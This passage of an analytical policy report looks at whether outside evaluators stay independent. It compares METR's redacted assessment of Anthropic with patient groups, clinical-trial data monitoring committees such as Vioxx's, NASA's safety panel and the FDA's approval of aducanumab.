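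These disagreements are better evidence of METR's independence than the main finding of its assessment, because METR publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning and wording. Their effect on Anthropic is less clear. METR could not make the company change its safeguards or delay a model, and correcting a report is a much smaller step than either. Anthropic did let METR publish its criticism, and the company's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, said that many of METR's conclusions about the acceleration matched his own.

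### Anthropic's reply to Parliament

On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic about METR's assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White said the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. The redactions had removed commercially sensitive material that "could accelerate other AI developers".

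That is a serious argument. If Anthropic has found a much faster way to train models, publishing the details would help its competitors and might also speed up the development that worries Parliament, and the company could not undo the disclosure. Attackers can also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public AI models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

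Developers may also grant access only if they can redact what evaluators publish. If Anthropic had expected METR to publish everything, it would probably have shown METR much less. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thought the report was worth having even with them. The public learned that an informed outsider believed Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which few people could have shown from published models alone.

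But the argument does not cover everything Anthropic withheld. A rival could use details of a training method, but would gain much less from learning that Anthropic's monitoring had missed something. Some information is both valuable to rivals and important for judging risk. A person familiar with past dealings with the developers told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. When Anthropic is the company being assessed, it has the final say in these disputes, so it can remove, for commercial reasons, evidence that the public needs.

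The danger of helping competitors is also a weaker reason for refusing to show the material to a few people in confidence. Anthropic had already shown it to METR on those terms. A parliamentary committee might be more likely than METR to leak it, and its members would need expert help to understand the data. White accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and described this as a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess, but did not propose a confidential briefing or having another technical expert read the material.

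The exchange also shows how far METR's work can make Anthropic answer to others. METR gave Byrne something specific to ask about, and Anthropic had to explain its redactions in writing to an elected politician. But METR could not help him further, because it had agreed not to reveal the evidence.

### Friends, tokens and the next invitation

METR relies mainly on donations. It says it has never accepted money from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. With that much money from other sources, METR can afford to lose any one developer's goodwill, at least financially.

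METR accepts large numbers of free tokens from developers. Gyges, its harshest critic, argues that these have a cash value, possibly in the millions of dollars. Losing the free tokens would probably not force METR to close, because it could use its donations to buy access to public models. But it could not buy a company's internal records if the company did not want to share them.

Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR is more independent financially than operationally. When its staff work inside Anthropic, they use the company's equipment, sit in its offices and see what it agrees to show them. Gyges points out that Anthropic can remove them at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss a government supervisor. METR also had only about 35 employees in September, while Anthropic had thousands.

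Gyges objects mainly to the personal relationships between evaluators and developers. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw. Kwak would expect cultural capture under these conditions, because evaluators and developers may share friends, professional interests and a belief that AI is dangerous. But people who believe AI could cause a catastrophe also have a strong reason to speak up when they find a problem.

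Careers and funding also connect METR and Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, used to lead Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, and now works at Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, supported the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Gyges says that several prominent METR employees used to hold senior roles at the funder. Gyges also suspects that $10 million METR received through a RAND Corporation programme came indirectly from Coefficient Giving, but admits to having no proof that anyone intended this. These links place METR and Anthropic in the same small professional world, but do not show that anyone at METR softened a finding because of them.

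The clearest evidence of such an effect comes from METR's own account of a pilot project it ran in early 2026 to assess risks at several developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this influenced its decisions. METR offered companies a "silent exit option", which presumably let them withdraw without publicity, and set "a relatively high bar" for which redactions to challenge.

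METR accepted some redactions that it might have fought if it had cared less about keeping the companies' cooperation. Models of repeated dealings predict that evaluators will keep quiet about some things in order to be invited back. Each redaction may have mattered little. METR said that companies had removed interesting details that supported its key claims, in some cases without any note to readers, but it did not say that the redactions had changed its main conclusions. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication to give them notice, and did not ask for their approval.

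METR deserves credit for admitting this, which a thoroughly captured evaluator probably would not have done, but the details are still missing. The admission also shows that an evaluator can concede points to a company without taking money or consciously favouring it, by deciding that an argument is not worth the damage to the relationship.

### Has METR become more lenient?

METR's published reviews of Anthropic do not show the growing leniency that capture would produce. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) judged the company's redactions justified on balance. In May 2026, METR said that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. That autumn, it criticised Anthropic's case on misalignment, questioned whether the company's models had passed a warning threshold and said that most of METR's own best evidence was missing. According to Brinsa, METR recorded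 Anthropic's reasons for those redactions without endorsing them.

A year is a short time, and Anthropic's models became more capable during it. METR may have grown more critical because the risks had grown. A new evaluator with the same access might have been even more critical. METR also knew that critics were watching the arrangement closely after Amodei's pledge, and it may be less firm once that attention fades.

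METR's conclusions have stayed critical, but readers' limited access to its important evidence has become a bigger problem. This pattern is easier to explain if the main constraint on METR is what it may publish. Replacing METR with a new evaluator would not improve access if Anthropic kept the same right to redact, and the new evaluator would lack what METR has learned about the company.

Apollo's four months at OpenAI will test a different arrangement. If OpenAI keeps to the agreed terms, it cannot ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any other cuts weaken its case. But after reading Apollo's reports, OpenAI will still decide whether to invite it back.

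## Do patient groups keep their independence from drug companies?

Patient groups have dealt with drug companies for much longer than METR and Apollo have dealt with AI developers. Drug companies have unpublished data and experimental medicines that patients want, and patients can offer advice, credibility and volunteers for trials. Many patient groups also take money from drug companies, while METR says it has never taken money from AI developers.

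### AIDS activists on the trial committees

The most impressive case of patient influence began with protests by ACT UP, an American AIDS group. *Impure Science* (Epstein, 1996) describes how its members won seats on the committees of the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, a government-funded network of researchers that decided which AIDS drugs to test and how. The activists therefore dealt at first with officials and academics, though drug companies had a large stake in the results.

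The activists taught themselves immunology and statistics, and in late 1989 some turned up uninvited at one of the network's meetings. Officials offered them an advisory group that would meet the researchers quarterly, but the activists wanted open meetings and votes. In May 1990, about a thousand people demonstrated at the National Institutes of Health, and police arrested 82. Anthony Fauci, who led the government's AIDS research, eventually agreed to open the meetings and give each of 22 community representatives a seat on a committee. By one account, he wanted the activists to tone down their rhetoric in return.

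The activists changed who could take part in trials. Researchers had often excluded people who took other medicines or had abnormal laboratory results. Activists questioned whether the science required this and, with support from some statisticians, got AIDS researchers to adopt looser rules, closer to those for cancer trials. Between 1988 and 1994, the share of white people among the network's new participants fell from 82% to 56%, and the ratio of men to women fell from about 13:1 to about 5:1. Epstein does not give activists all the credit, but the network's minutes record an official telling researchers that they were under "a great deal of political pressure" to recruit more widely.

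Activists also helped patients get drugs sooner. A policy called expanded access let companies supply experimental drugs to people outside the trials. Another, accelerated approval, let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) license a drug on early signs that it worked, as long as the company kept studying it. One such sign was a rise in CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. Epstein concludes that without the activists, the FDA would not have accepted CD4 counts as evidence in 1991, or approved a combination of the drugs AZT and ddC in 1992.

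Faster approval is weaker evidence of the activists' power than the committee seats are, because the activists had strong allies in pushing for it. Faster approval let drug companies start selling their products earlier, and a White House council on deregulation supported it. Many researchers, by contrast, had opposed letting activists onto the committees.

The activists' success also had a downside. Concorde, a European trial of AZT, cast doubt on CD4 counts as a guide to whether a drug helps patients. One researcher complained that activists had set AIDS research back ten years by insisting on such measures, though Epstein considers this an exaggeration.

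### Were the insiders absorbed?

The committee seats divided the movement. Women in ACT UP had to stage a sit-in to get a meeting with officials whom the men on its treatment committee met routinely. In December 1990, at the end of a conference on women and HIV, three of the women ran into members of that committee who were on their way to a social event with the same officials. Women activists proposed a six-month halt to face-to-face meetings with the government. The core of the treatment committee left ACT UP and founded the Treatment Action Group (TAG).

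Epstein thinks the choice between "victory" and "co-optation" is too simple, and the book contains evidence for both. Garance Franke-Ruta, who joined ACT UP at 17 and later belonged to TAG, said that activists had asked for less as they learned what was possible. John Phair, who had chaired the trial network's executive committee, valued the activists because they knew which trials patients would accept. But he noticed that some had become so sophisticated that they forgot an idea "might not sell" to patients. These activists had spent years among scientists whose respect they needed, which fits Kwak's idea of cultural capture.

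But TAG's new outlook made it tougher on drug companies. In 1994, it warned that accelerated approval, which activists had fought for, might encourage companies to produce mediocre drugs and neglect the follow-up studies they owed. When Hoffmann-La Roche sought quick approval for a new AIDS drug based on a 24-week study, TAG called for trials with as many as 5,000 people, with expanded access for other patients in the meantime. Activists in San Francisco complained that TAG was thinking like a scientist and forgetting people who needed a drug immediately. TAG had moved closer to the researchers and further from the companies, so any claim that it was captured should specify which group captured it.

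The seats did not give activists control of the trials either. In *The Crisis in Clinical AIDS Research*, Harrington (1993), one of TAG's leaders, wrote that activists had votes on every committee but that many of their original criticisms still applied.

### Boards that companies do not choose

AIDS activists also questioned drug companies directly, through community advisory boards of patients and their advocates. EURORDIS, an alliance of European rare disease groups, has adapted this model and written a charter for companies to sign. Under the charter, networks of patients choose each board's members, and the same board advises competing companies, such as those developing drugs for cystic fibrosis. By late 2021, the boards had held 20 meetings, worked with 22 companies and reviewed 36 trial plans, according to *EuroCAB, EURORDIS's programme for Community Advisory Boards* (Houÿez, 2021).

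AI developers have considered barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once, to protect the companies' secrets. The EURORDIS boards do nearly the opposite. They keep the advantages of seeing several companies and rely on confidentiality agreements, but these may prevent members from telling other patients what they have learned.

The charter is weaker than it first appears. EURORDIS describes the boards as led by patients, but under the charter patients and the company set the agenda together. The charter is not legally binding, and a company that breaks it faces only "good faith discussions". EURORDIS publishes a list of the companies it believes are following the charter, so it can presumably embarrass a company by removing it.

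After each meeting, the board sends the company a letter proposing next steps, and the company is supposed to explain why it will or won't follow them. This is close to Bovens's requirement of a duty to explain. Camp, Borroni and colleagues surveyed participants after 15 meetings in 2022 and 2023 and reported the results in *Evaluation of the methodology of independent Community Advisory Boards in health products* (2026). The table shows how many agreed with four of the survey's statements.

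| Statement | Board members (86) | Company staff (44) |
|---|---|---|
| The meeting was useful | 86% | 93% |
| The company understood the board's point of view | 80% | 91% |
| The board's input would influence the company's future research or actions | 73% | 84% |
| The company would reconsider its plans | 59% | 89% |

The two groups disagreed most about whether the company would reconsider its plans. Camp and colleagues suggest that companies need more time to act than patients expect, and that they don't explain clearly what happens to advice inside the company. The staff who attend these meetings may also be unable to change a trial themselves, even if they are sincere. Only 55% of the participants replied, and some of the study's authors work for the organisations that run the programme. The survey measured what people expected, not what companies went on to do.

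The European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, may soon become involved. Houyez (2026), in *Framework for shared patient input in a specific indication across products*, outlines a pilot in which the agency would organise two or three boards. This would resemble tripartism, because the regulator, the company and the patients would all deal with one another. Houyez also asks whether doctors should attend, since they tend to overshadow patients.

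### How many groups take industry money

Most large patient groups in the United States take money from the companies whose products their members use. *Conflicts of Interest for Patient-Advocacy Organizations* (McCoy, Carniol and colleagues, 2017) examined the tax records, annual reports and websites of 104 national groups, each with an income of at least $7.5 million a year. Of these, 83% received money from drug, device or biotechnology companies. The true share may be higher, because 13 of the other 18 groups published nothing about their donors. Only one group said it refused industry money. More than a third had a current industry executive on the board, and only 12% had published a policy on conflicts between the organisation and its donors.

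Such ties are common, but these figures don't measure how much the groups depend on them. A charity can manage without a donor that provides 2% of its income, but may close without one that provides 60%. Of the 59 groups that published amounts, 11 got at least a tenth of their income from industry and 20 got less. The other 28 gave ranges too vague to classify.

Rose and colleagues (2017) surveyed a random sample of American patient groups, most of them far smaller. According to MDedge's *Two-thirds of patient advocacy groups receive industry funding*, 289 of the 439 leaders they approached replied. About 67% of the groups took industry money, and 12% of those relied on it for more than half their income. Only 8% of the leaders said they felt pressure to conform to corporate donors' interests. This is only partly reassuring, because a leader who avoids the subject of drug prices to protect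 next year's grant may not think of that as pressure, or may not want to admit it.

Other research suggests these American results are fairly typical. *Financial relationships between patient and consumer representatives and the health industry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found that a median of 62% of groups reported industry funding in questionnaires, and 75% reported it on their websites. A 2026 review, *Patient organizations involvement in healthcare*, reports that most groups do not depend on industry funding, although a few in Britain rely on it heavily.

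Drug companies also fund groups whose members advise the government. The FDA's drug committees include a consumer representative and usually a patient representative. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 committee meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of the meetings, at least one of these representatives was active in a group that had taken drug company money that year. At 11%, the money came from the company whose drug the committee was reviewing, and often nobody disclosed the connection at the meeting.

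Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether these ties affected votes. One or two representatives will seldom decide a vote, and the FDA can overrule a committee, as it did in 2021 when it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. But the representatives also speak in the discussion, where other members may assume they speak for ordinary patients.

### Opioids and the positions that groups take

The dispute over opioid prescribing let researchers compare groups' funding with what the groups said. After a sharp rise in addiction and overdose deaths, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) drafted a guideline on prescribing opioids for chronic pain. It invited public comments but did not require organisations to disclose their financial conflicts of interest (Healio, 2017).

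Lin and colleagues (2017) looked up who funded the organisations that commented on the CDC's draft opioid guideline. About 80% of the organisations supported the draft, but opposition was much more common among those with financial ties to opioid makers, according to Pacific Standard's *Why Some Doctors’ Groups Blocked Opioid Reform*. The sample included doctors' groups as well as patient groups. Two of the researchers had earlier written to the CDC in "unqualified support" of the guideline, but that would not by itself make industry-funded groups more likely to oppose it.

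In a 2018 US Senate report, Senator Claire McCaskill's staff found that five opioid makers had paid nearly $9 million to 14 advocacy groups and professional societies between 2012 and 2017. The payments show that the companies thought these groups were worth supporting, but not what the groups would have said without the money.

A systematic review by Fabbri and colleagues in the *BMJ* (2020) found only four studies that compared patient groups' industry funding with their positions on controversial issues. *Commercial influences on patient and public involvement* notes that industry-funded groups generally supported their sponsors' interests.

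### Did the money change anyone's mind?

A link between funding and opinion has at least two explanations. Groups may adjust their views to please a donor, or companies may give money to groups that already agree with them. For example, a charity for people in chronic pain might oppose limits on opioids because some of its members rely on them, and an opioid maker would want to fund the charity because of that position. *Commercial influences on patient and public involvement* accepts that both happen.

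The AIDS movement shows how easily an observer could mistake a view that a group already held for one that its funding produced. Project Inform, an activist group in San Francisco, campaigned in 1991 for the FDA to approve AIDS drugs on early evidence. In 1992, it accepted $150,000 from Burroughs Wellcome, which made AZT, to upgrade its computers. In 1994, it defended accelerated approval when the Treatment Action Group (TAG) raised doubts. A survey that year would have found an industry-funded group taking a position that suited industry. Project Inform held that view before it received the grant, so the grant cannot explain it, though the money may have made the view harder to abandon.

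Researchers can study whether drug companies fund patient groups that match their commercial interests by comparing payments with products. *Industry funding of patient organisations in the UK* (Gentilini and Parvanova, 2023) compared payments from 74 companies to 341 British groups with the drugs each company sold or was developing. *Five years of pharmaceutical industry funding of patient organisations in Sweden* (Mulinari, Vilhelmsson and colleagues, 2020) made a similar comparison using 1,337 payment reports. To learn whether the money changes what groups say, researchers would need to follow the same groups before and after they gain or lose a donor.

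Policymakers have reason to worry under either explanation. McCoy told KFF Health News, in *Patient Advocacy Groups Rake In Donations From Pharma*, that "the 'patient' voice is speaking with a pharma accent." This can happen even if no group ever changes its mind. Groups that agree with industry can afford more staff, travel and publicity than those that don't, so an official who listens to all of them will get a skewed idea of what patients want.

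If money changes a patient group's views, the group can protect itself by limiting how much it takes from any one company. Such limits will not help if companies choose to fund groups that already agree with them. Governments or foundations would then need to fund the groups that companies pass over.

### Arnstein's ladder

Hospitals and research teams also recruit individual patients as advisors, and critics often worry that these roles are only for show. The usual test is the eight-rung ladder of citizen participation that Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser in the US housing department, described in 1969. On the two lowest rungs (manipulation and therapy), officials try to win people over or soothe them. Arnstein called the next three (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, because people may hear and be heard but cannot make anyone act. On the top three (partnership, delegated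 power and citizen control), people share the power to decide or hold it themselves.

OpenAI's well-being council would be on the consultation rung of Arnstein's ladder. The EURORDIS boards are probably there too, or slightly higher because they choose their own members and help set the agenda. Arnstein used "placation" for having a few seats on a board that others control, which would also cover the AIDS activists' seats. Yet the activists changed the trials considerably. The ladder is a good guide to formal power, but people with little formal power can still have influence if the other side needs their cooperation.

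Counting the decisions that changed is a better test, but few researchers have done so. Camp and colleagues cite a 2022 case study of patients who took part in the European Medicines Agency's early advice to drug developers. About 20% of the patients' contributions led to a change in the development plan. That share is substantial, but the changes could be anything from a new measure of success to a shorter questionnaire.

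More often, studies describe changes without measuring them systematically. *Patient involvement in rare diseases research* discusses a board of 15 people from scleroderma groups in ten countries who advised a trial's sponsor. They helped adapt the trial's procedures and design tools for opening medicine bottles and blister packs, which could make a real difference to people whose hands the disease has stiffened. But a company already has good reason to make its medicine easier to take, so the sponsor gave up little by listening.

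### Where leverage came from

AIDS activists could influence whether patients cooperated with drug trials, and researchers could not get that cooperation elsewhere. A trial needs volunteers who take the drug they are given and stay until the end, but patients who disliked a trial had alternatives. By late 1991, as many as 10,000 Americans may have been taking the drug ddC from underground laboratories, according to the head of a club that supplied it. Researchers who ignored the activists risked designing trials that patients would not finish.

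People with rare diseases have a similar advantage, because a company may struggle to find enough of them for a trial. But an AI developer can build and sell a model without help from anyone on its advisory council.

Numbers and organisation also mattered. Gay men in large cities could find one another easily and already had newspapers and community groups. Americans with haemophilia had very high rates of HIV infection from contaminated blood products, but they were few and widely scattered. They organised much later, which suggests that an urgent grievance is not enough to make patients organise quickly.

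The activists were also free to walk out. In early 1993, the members of Hoffmann-La Roche's own community advisory board resigned together after the company had delayed human trials of a promising new type of AIDS drug for more than a year. TAG and ACT UP threatened a boycott, writing that there could be "no more polite dialogue". The members lost their direct line to the company, but they still had organisations that could campaign against it. A charity that gets most of its income from one company would find it much harder to walk out.

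Taking some industry money did not always stop a patient group from criticizing a company's drug. TAG accepted small donations from Burroughs Wellcome, yet it argued that nobody had proved AZT alone helped people without symptoms. Competition also helped keep TAG independent, because activists in ACT UP and Project Inform knew enough to challenge it, and patients could turn to them if they thought TAG had grown too close to the researchers. Ayres and Braithwaite hoped for this kind of competition when they proposed giving several public interest groups access to a regulator's dealings.

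Such competition can be unpleasant for the insiders, but some of them wanted it. Michelle Roland, a treatment activist in the San Francisco area, said she could do really good work only if people "who do not know what I know" kept reminding her what was at stake.

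## How do independent safety boards stay independent, and when do they fail?

The outside experts who monitor clinical trials are in much the same position as AI evaluators. A company usually chooses them, pays them and can reject their advice. Their advantage over evaluators is that, while the trial is running, they know how patients on the drug are doing compared with the other patients, and the company does not.

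### How a data monitoring committee works

A data monitoring committee is a group of outside experts, mostly doctors and statisticians, that reviews a trial's interim results and tells the sponsor, often a drug company, whether to continue, change or stop the trial. Advisors to the US National Institutes of Health proposed such committees in 1967 because they thought people closely involved in a trial could not judge its early results objectively.

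The FDA's latest advice is the FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). This is still a draft and not in effect, as Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* points out, and it would replace FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006). US rules require a committee only for some emergency trials in which patients cannot give consent. The FDA strongly recommends one whenever participants risk death or serious harm, and describes a process like this:

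1. The sponsor, the trial's steering committee or both appoint the members. The sponsor can pay them for this work, but they should have no other current financial ties to it or its direct competitors. People with strong views about the treatment are usually unsuitable too.
2. The sponsor and the committee agree on a written charter, ideally before the first patient joins. It sets out when the committee meets, what data it sees and who may attend.
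3. A separate statistician compares the patients who got the drug with those who did not.
4. The committee discusses practical matters, such as recruitment, with the sponsor in an open session. It then discusses the comparison in a closed session, with only the statistician present.
5. The committee sends the sponsor a recommendation, and the sponsor decides whether to accept it.

The comparison between treatment groups stays secret because knowing it could bias the rest of the trial. Ellenberg (2012), in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity*, gives the example of a heart failure trial whose sponsor wants to change the main measure of success to survival. If the people deciding this already know that more patients are surviving on the drug, nobody can trust the final result. Secrecy also strengthens the committee, because a sponsor can't dispute the committee's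 reading of the data without looking at the data itself, which may ruin the trial.

### When a committee should stop a trial

Early results can mislead. If a drug does nothing, a single test at the usual 5% threshold will wrongly find an effect one time in 20. If the committee tests the growing data five times at that threshold, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%. Statisticians therefore designed rules that require stronger evidence at each look. The table shows how small the p-value must be to stop a trial under two common rules. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug has no effect.

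| Look (of five, evenly spaced) | Pocock's rule | O'Brien and Fleming's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

Both rules keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. O'Brien and Fleming's rule makes it very hard to stop early, but a trial that runs to the end loses little of its ability to detect a real effect.

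Committees usually accept weaker evidence when the drug seems to be causing harm, because it would be wrong to keep exposing patients until the proof is overwhelming. They can also recommend stopping for futility, when the trial is unlikely to succeed even if it continues. Members treat all these rules as guidelines. For example, if a drug passes the test for benefit just as an unexpected side effect appears, the committee might want more data on whether the benefit is worth the risk.

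Sponsors have good reasons to follow a committee's advice even though they are free to reject it. The FDA can request the committee's records once the trial is over, and it can order a trial to stop. If patients were harmed after a company ignored a warning, their lawyers would also want those records. Stopping a futile trial saves the company money, and stopping a successful one early may get the drug to market sooner. According to the FDA, committees most often recommend continuing as planned, which requires no change from the sponsor. A high rate of compliance would therefore be weak evidence of a committee's influence. The hard cases are when the committee finds that a valuable drug is harming people.

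### Two trials of Vioxx

Merck's painkiller Vioxx went through one trial that ended on its safety panel's advice and another that the panel let continue. The later trial tested whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the colon. In September 2004, its safety panel found that patients on Vioxx were having more heart attacks and strokes than those on a placebo. The panel immediately had the study stopped, as NPR (2006) reported, and Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide. In the final count, 46 patients on Vioxx had suffered a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on the placebo. Merck gave up a drug that had earned about $2.5 billion the year before, although continuing to sell it would have carried enormous legal risks.

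The earlier trial, VIGOR, began in 1999 and compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Merck hoped to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach, and the drug did roughly halve the number of serious stomach problems. But patients on Vioxx also had more heart attacks, as *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* describes.

VIGOR's committee watched this gap widen during the trial. *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest* (2006) quotes an NPR investigation into what happened next. At their last meeting, in December 1999, the five members decided that the heart problems were not serious enough to stop the trial, but asked Merck to analyse them as soon as possible. Merck wanted to wait. When the chair, the rheumatologist Michael Weinblatt, insisted, Merck proposed counting only the heart problems reported at least a month before the trial ended, and Weinblatt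 agreed. As a result, Merck left three of the 20 heart attacks among Vioxx patients out of its article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

Weinblatt and his wife owned $73,000 of Merck stock when he became chair. In March 2000, 11 days before the trial ended, he signed a contract to advise Merck on Vioxx and similar drugs for 12 days over two years, at $5,000 a day. Another member, David Bjorkman, first told NPR that he had not spoken for Merck while on the committee, but then found that he had given paid talks for the company in the summer of 1999. A Merck employee attended every meeting, including the private ones, and wrote the minutes.

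Weinblatt replied that he had always used his independent medical judgement, and that the committee had finished its work before he signed the contract. The committee said it had been unable to tell whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Several experts told NPR that the committee should have stopped the trial anyway. One of them, Curt Furberg, said there was no good evidence that naproxen protected the heart.

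*What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (Krumholz, Ross and colleagues, 2007) pointed out that Weinblatt's shares broke Merck's own guidelines for such committees. Ted Mayer, a lawyer for Merck, replied that all four authors had worked as consultants for people suing the company, and that one expected to receive about $300,000 for himself and his assistants. Mayer also said that Merck had presented the missing heart attacks at a public FDA meeting in February 2001. Merck did present the data there, but doctors who read only the journal article would not have known about those heart attacks.

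### Why VIGOR's committee failed

The timing makes it hard to prove that money influenced the committee's decision to let the trial continue. Weinblatt signed his contract after that decision, so the contract could have influenced him only if he was expecting it. He already owned the shares, which would probably have fallen if the trial had stopped. But he also pressed Merck for an analysis it did not want to do, which someone who had been bought would be unlikely to do. Ellenberg suggests that such ties might have made him less rigorous without his noticing, but says nobody can ever prove or disprove this.

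The trial's design probably mattered at least as much. The 2004 trial compared Vioxx with a placebo, so its safety panel could attribute the extra heart attacks to the drug. VIGOR's committee had to interpret a difference in heart attacks between two active drugs. Mayer defended the committee's mix of rheumatologists, gastroenterologists and a statistician as suitable for a trial about stomach problems, but when the danger turned out to be in the heart, the committee had no cardiologist to judge how plausible Merck's preferred explanation was.

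Weinblatt's compromise over the cutoff date is more worrying than the original decision. The committee had asked for an analysis of heart attacks, and Merck turned this into an analysis that missed some of them. An informed chair who had no further business with Merck might have refused. The closed sessions did not protect the committee either, because a Merck employee sat in on them.

Government sponsors can also put pressure on a committee. During the Women's Health Initiative, a set of large trials that included hormone treatment after menopause, staff of the US heart institute that funded it insisted on attending all of the committee's discussions and sometimes pressed it to decide a particular way. The institute later said that when such committees gave it unwelcome advice, it worked with them on revised advice that it would accept. Ellenberg notes that many committee members also depended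 on the government for research grants. The institute has since allowed committees to meet without its staff.

Some reformers want an independent public body to choose the members. Ellenberg doubts that one organisation could find suitable experts for every industry trial, and suggests that the FDA or an ethics board could review each company's choices instead. In a small field, it is hard to find experts with no ties to the company. *A joint industry‐sponsored data monitoring committee model* describes four companies that struggled to recruit hormone specialists for a committee because the companies had worked with so many of the leading ones. They paid the members through a contractor, and concluded that they could also have let the contractor or a professional association look for candidates. AI developers would have the same problem, since many people who understand their models have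 worked for one of them or hope to.

### NASA's safety panel

A data monitoring committee disbands when its trial ends, but NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel has existed for almost 60 years. Congress created it after a launch-pad fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in January 1967. NASA's administrator appoints up to nine members to six-year terms, and up to four may be NASA employees. Under the original law, the panel reviewed safety studies and advised the administrator about hazards, but could not stop a launch.

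The panel's members did not become too friendly to criticise NASA. In April 2002, Richard Blomberg, who had just stepped down as chair, told Congress that he had never been so worried about the space shuttle's safety in all his years of involvement. NASA was putting off improvements to the shuttle and repairs to ageing ground equipment, and he warned that nobody would know when the agency had cut the safety margin too far. Ten months later, the shuttle *Columbia* broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

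Blomberg had not predicted the cause, a piece of insulating foam that hit the wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The panel was right that the shuttle programme was under too much strain, but engineers could not have used such a general warning to decide whether a particular flight was safe.

Just after the accident, the *New York Times* reported that NASA had removed five of the panel's nine members and two consultants following earlier warnings about safety. Some of those removed believed NASA wanted to silence them. NASA said it had changed the panel's rules to bring in younger people with newer skills. Both may be true. Regular turnover has advantages, but when the organisation under review decides who leaves, it can use turnover to remove critics.

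The board that investigated the *Columbia* accident concluded that the panel had had little influence on NASA. Members of Congress also criticised the panel, and all nine of its members resigned in September 2003. Unlike Axon's advisors, who resigned in protest at the company, NASA's advisors left because other people had lost confidence in them. Yet the panel had given a clear warning, and neither NASA nor Congress had acted on it in time.

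NASA then appointed a new panel. In 2005, Congress changed the law so that the panel advises Congress as well as the administrator and sends both an annual report. The panel now reports to a body that NASA does not control, though NASA still chooses the members. Warning Congress does not guarantee action, since Blomberg had testified there in person and the shuttle kept flying.

In the winter of 2025–26, the panel was still pressing NASA, this time over a 2024 flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule. Thrusters had failed as the capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station, and NASA brought it home without them. The panel criticised NASA for never formally declaring a mishap, which would have triggered an independent investigation. In February 2026, NASA put the flight in its most serious category of mishap. The panel had argued for this embarrassing admission, but NASA also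 had a new administrator by then, Jared Isaacman, who had no earlier decision to defend.

### The aducanumab case

FDA staff reviewing the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab worked closely with its maker, Biogen, for more than a year. The FDA's outside advisory committee on neurological drugs met for only one day to consider it.

In March 2019, Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab after a data monitoring committee's interim analysis suggested they would fail. Biogen then analysed a larger set of data and found that patients on a high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo. The other trial still showed no benefit. Biogen argued that the successful trial was the better guide because more of its patients had received the full dose for long enough.

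FDA staff helped Biogen work out how to present this evidence, and the two prepared a joint briefing document for the advisory committee. The FDA's statistical reviewer disagreed with the document's favourable view. In November 2020, the committee considered whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes.

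The FDA still approved aducanumab in June 2021. It used accelerated approval because the drug removed clumps of a protein called amyloid from the brain, which the agency considered reasonably likely to help patients. At the November meeting, the FDA had told the committee that it was not relying on amyloid in this way, so the members never voted on the FDA's reason for approving the drug. Three of them resigned within days of the decision. One, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard, called it probably the worst drug approval in recent US history.

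In December 2022, staff of two committees of the House of Representatives published an investigation that called the FDA's approval process for Biogen's drug "rife with irregularities". They found at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the year from July 2019, but could not establish the full number because the FDA had not kept proper records of them all. They criticised the joint briefing document, and found that the FDA had spent nine months considering the drug for ordinary approval, then switched to accelerated approval after only about three weeks of review.

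The FDA replied that it had based its decision on the scientific evidence, and that frequent contact with companies is part of its job because it needs good information. Its internal review had not found the contacts with Biogen improper. This defence has some force, because Alzheimer's patients had few options, patient groups were pressing for approval, and a company with confusing results needs to know what analysis the regulator will accept. Lecanemab, another drug that clears amyloid, later slowed patients' decline in a large trial, so the FDA's theory that clearing amyloid helps patients was at least reasonable.

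The number of meetings is therefore weak evidence of capture. The missing records and the joint document are stronger evidence, because they made it harder for outsiders to check what the FDA's staff believed and why. Officials who spend a year helping to build an argument are also poorly placed to judge it. The FDA's staff may have been sincerely persuaded, but most experts who saw the same evidence without having helped to build the argument were not.

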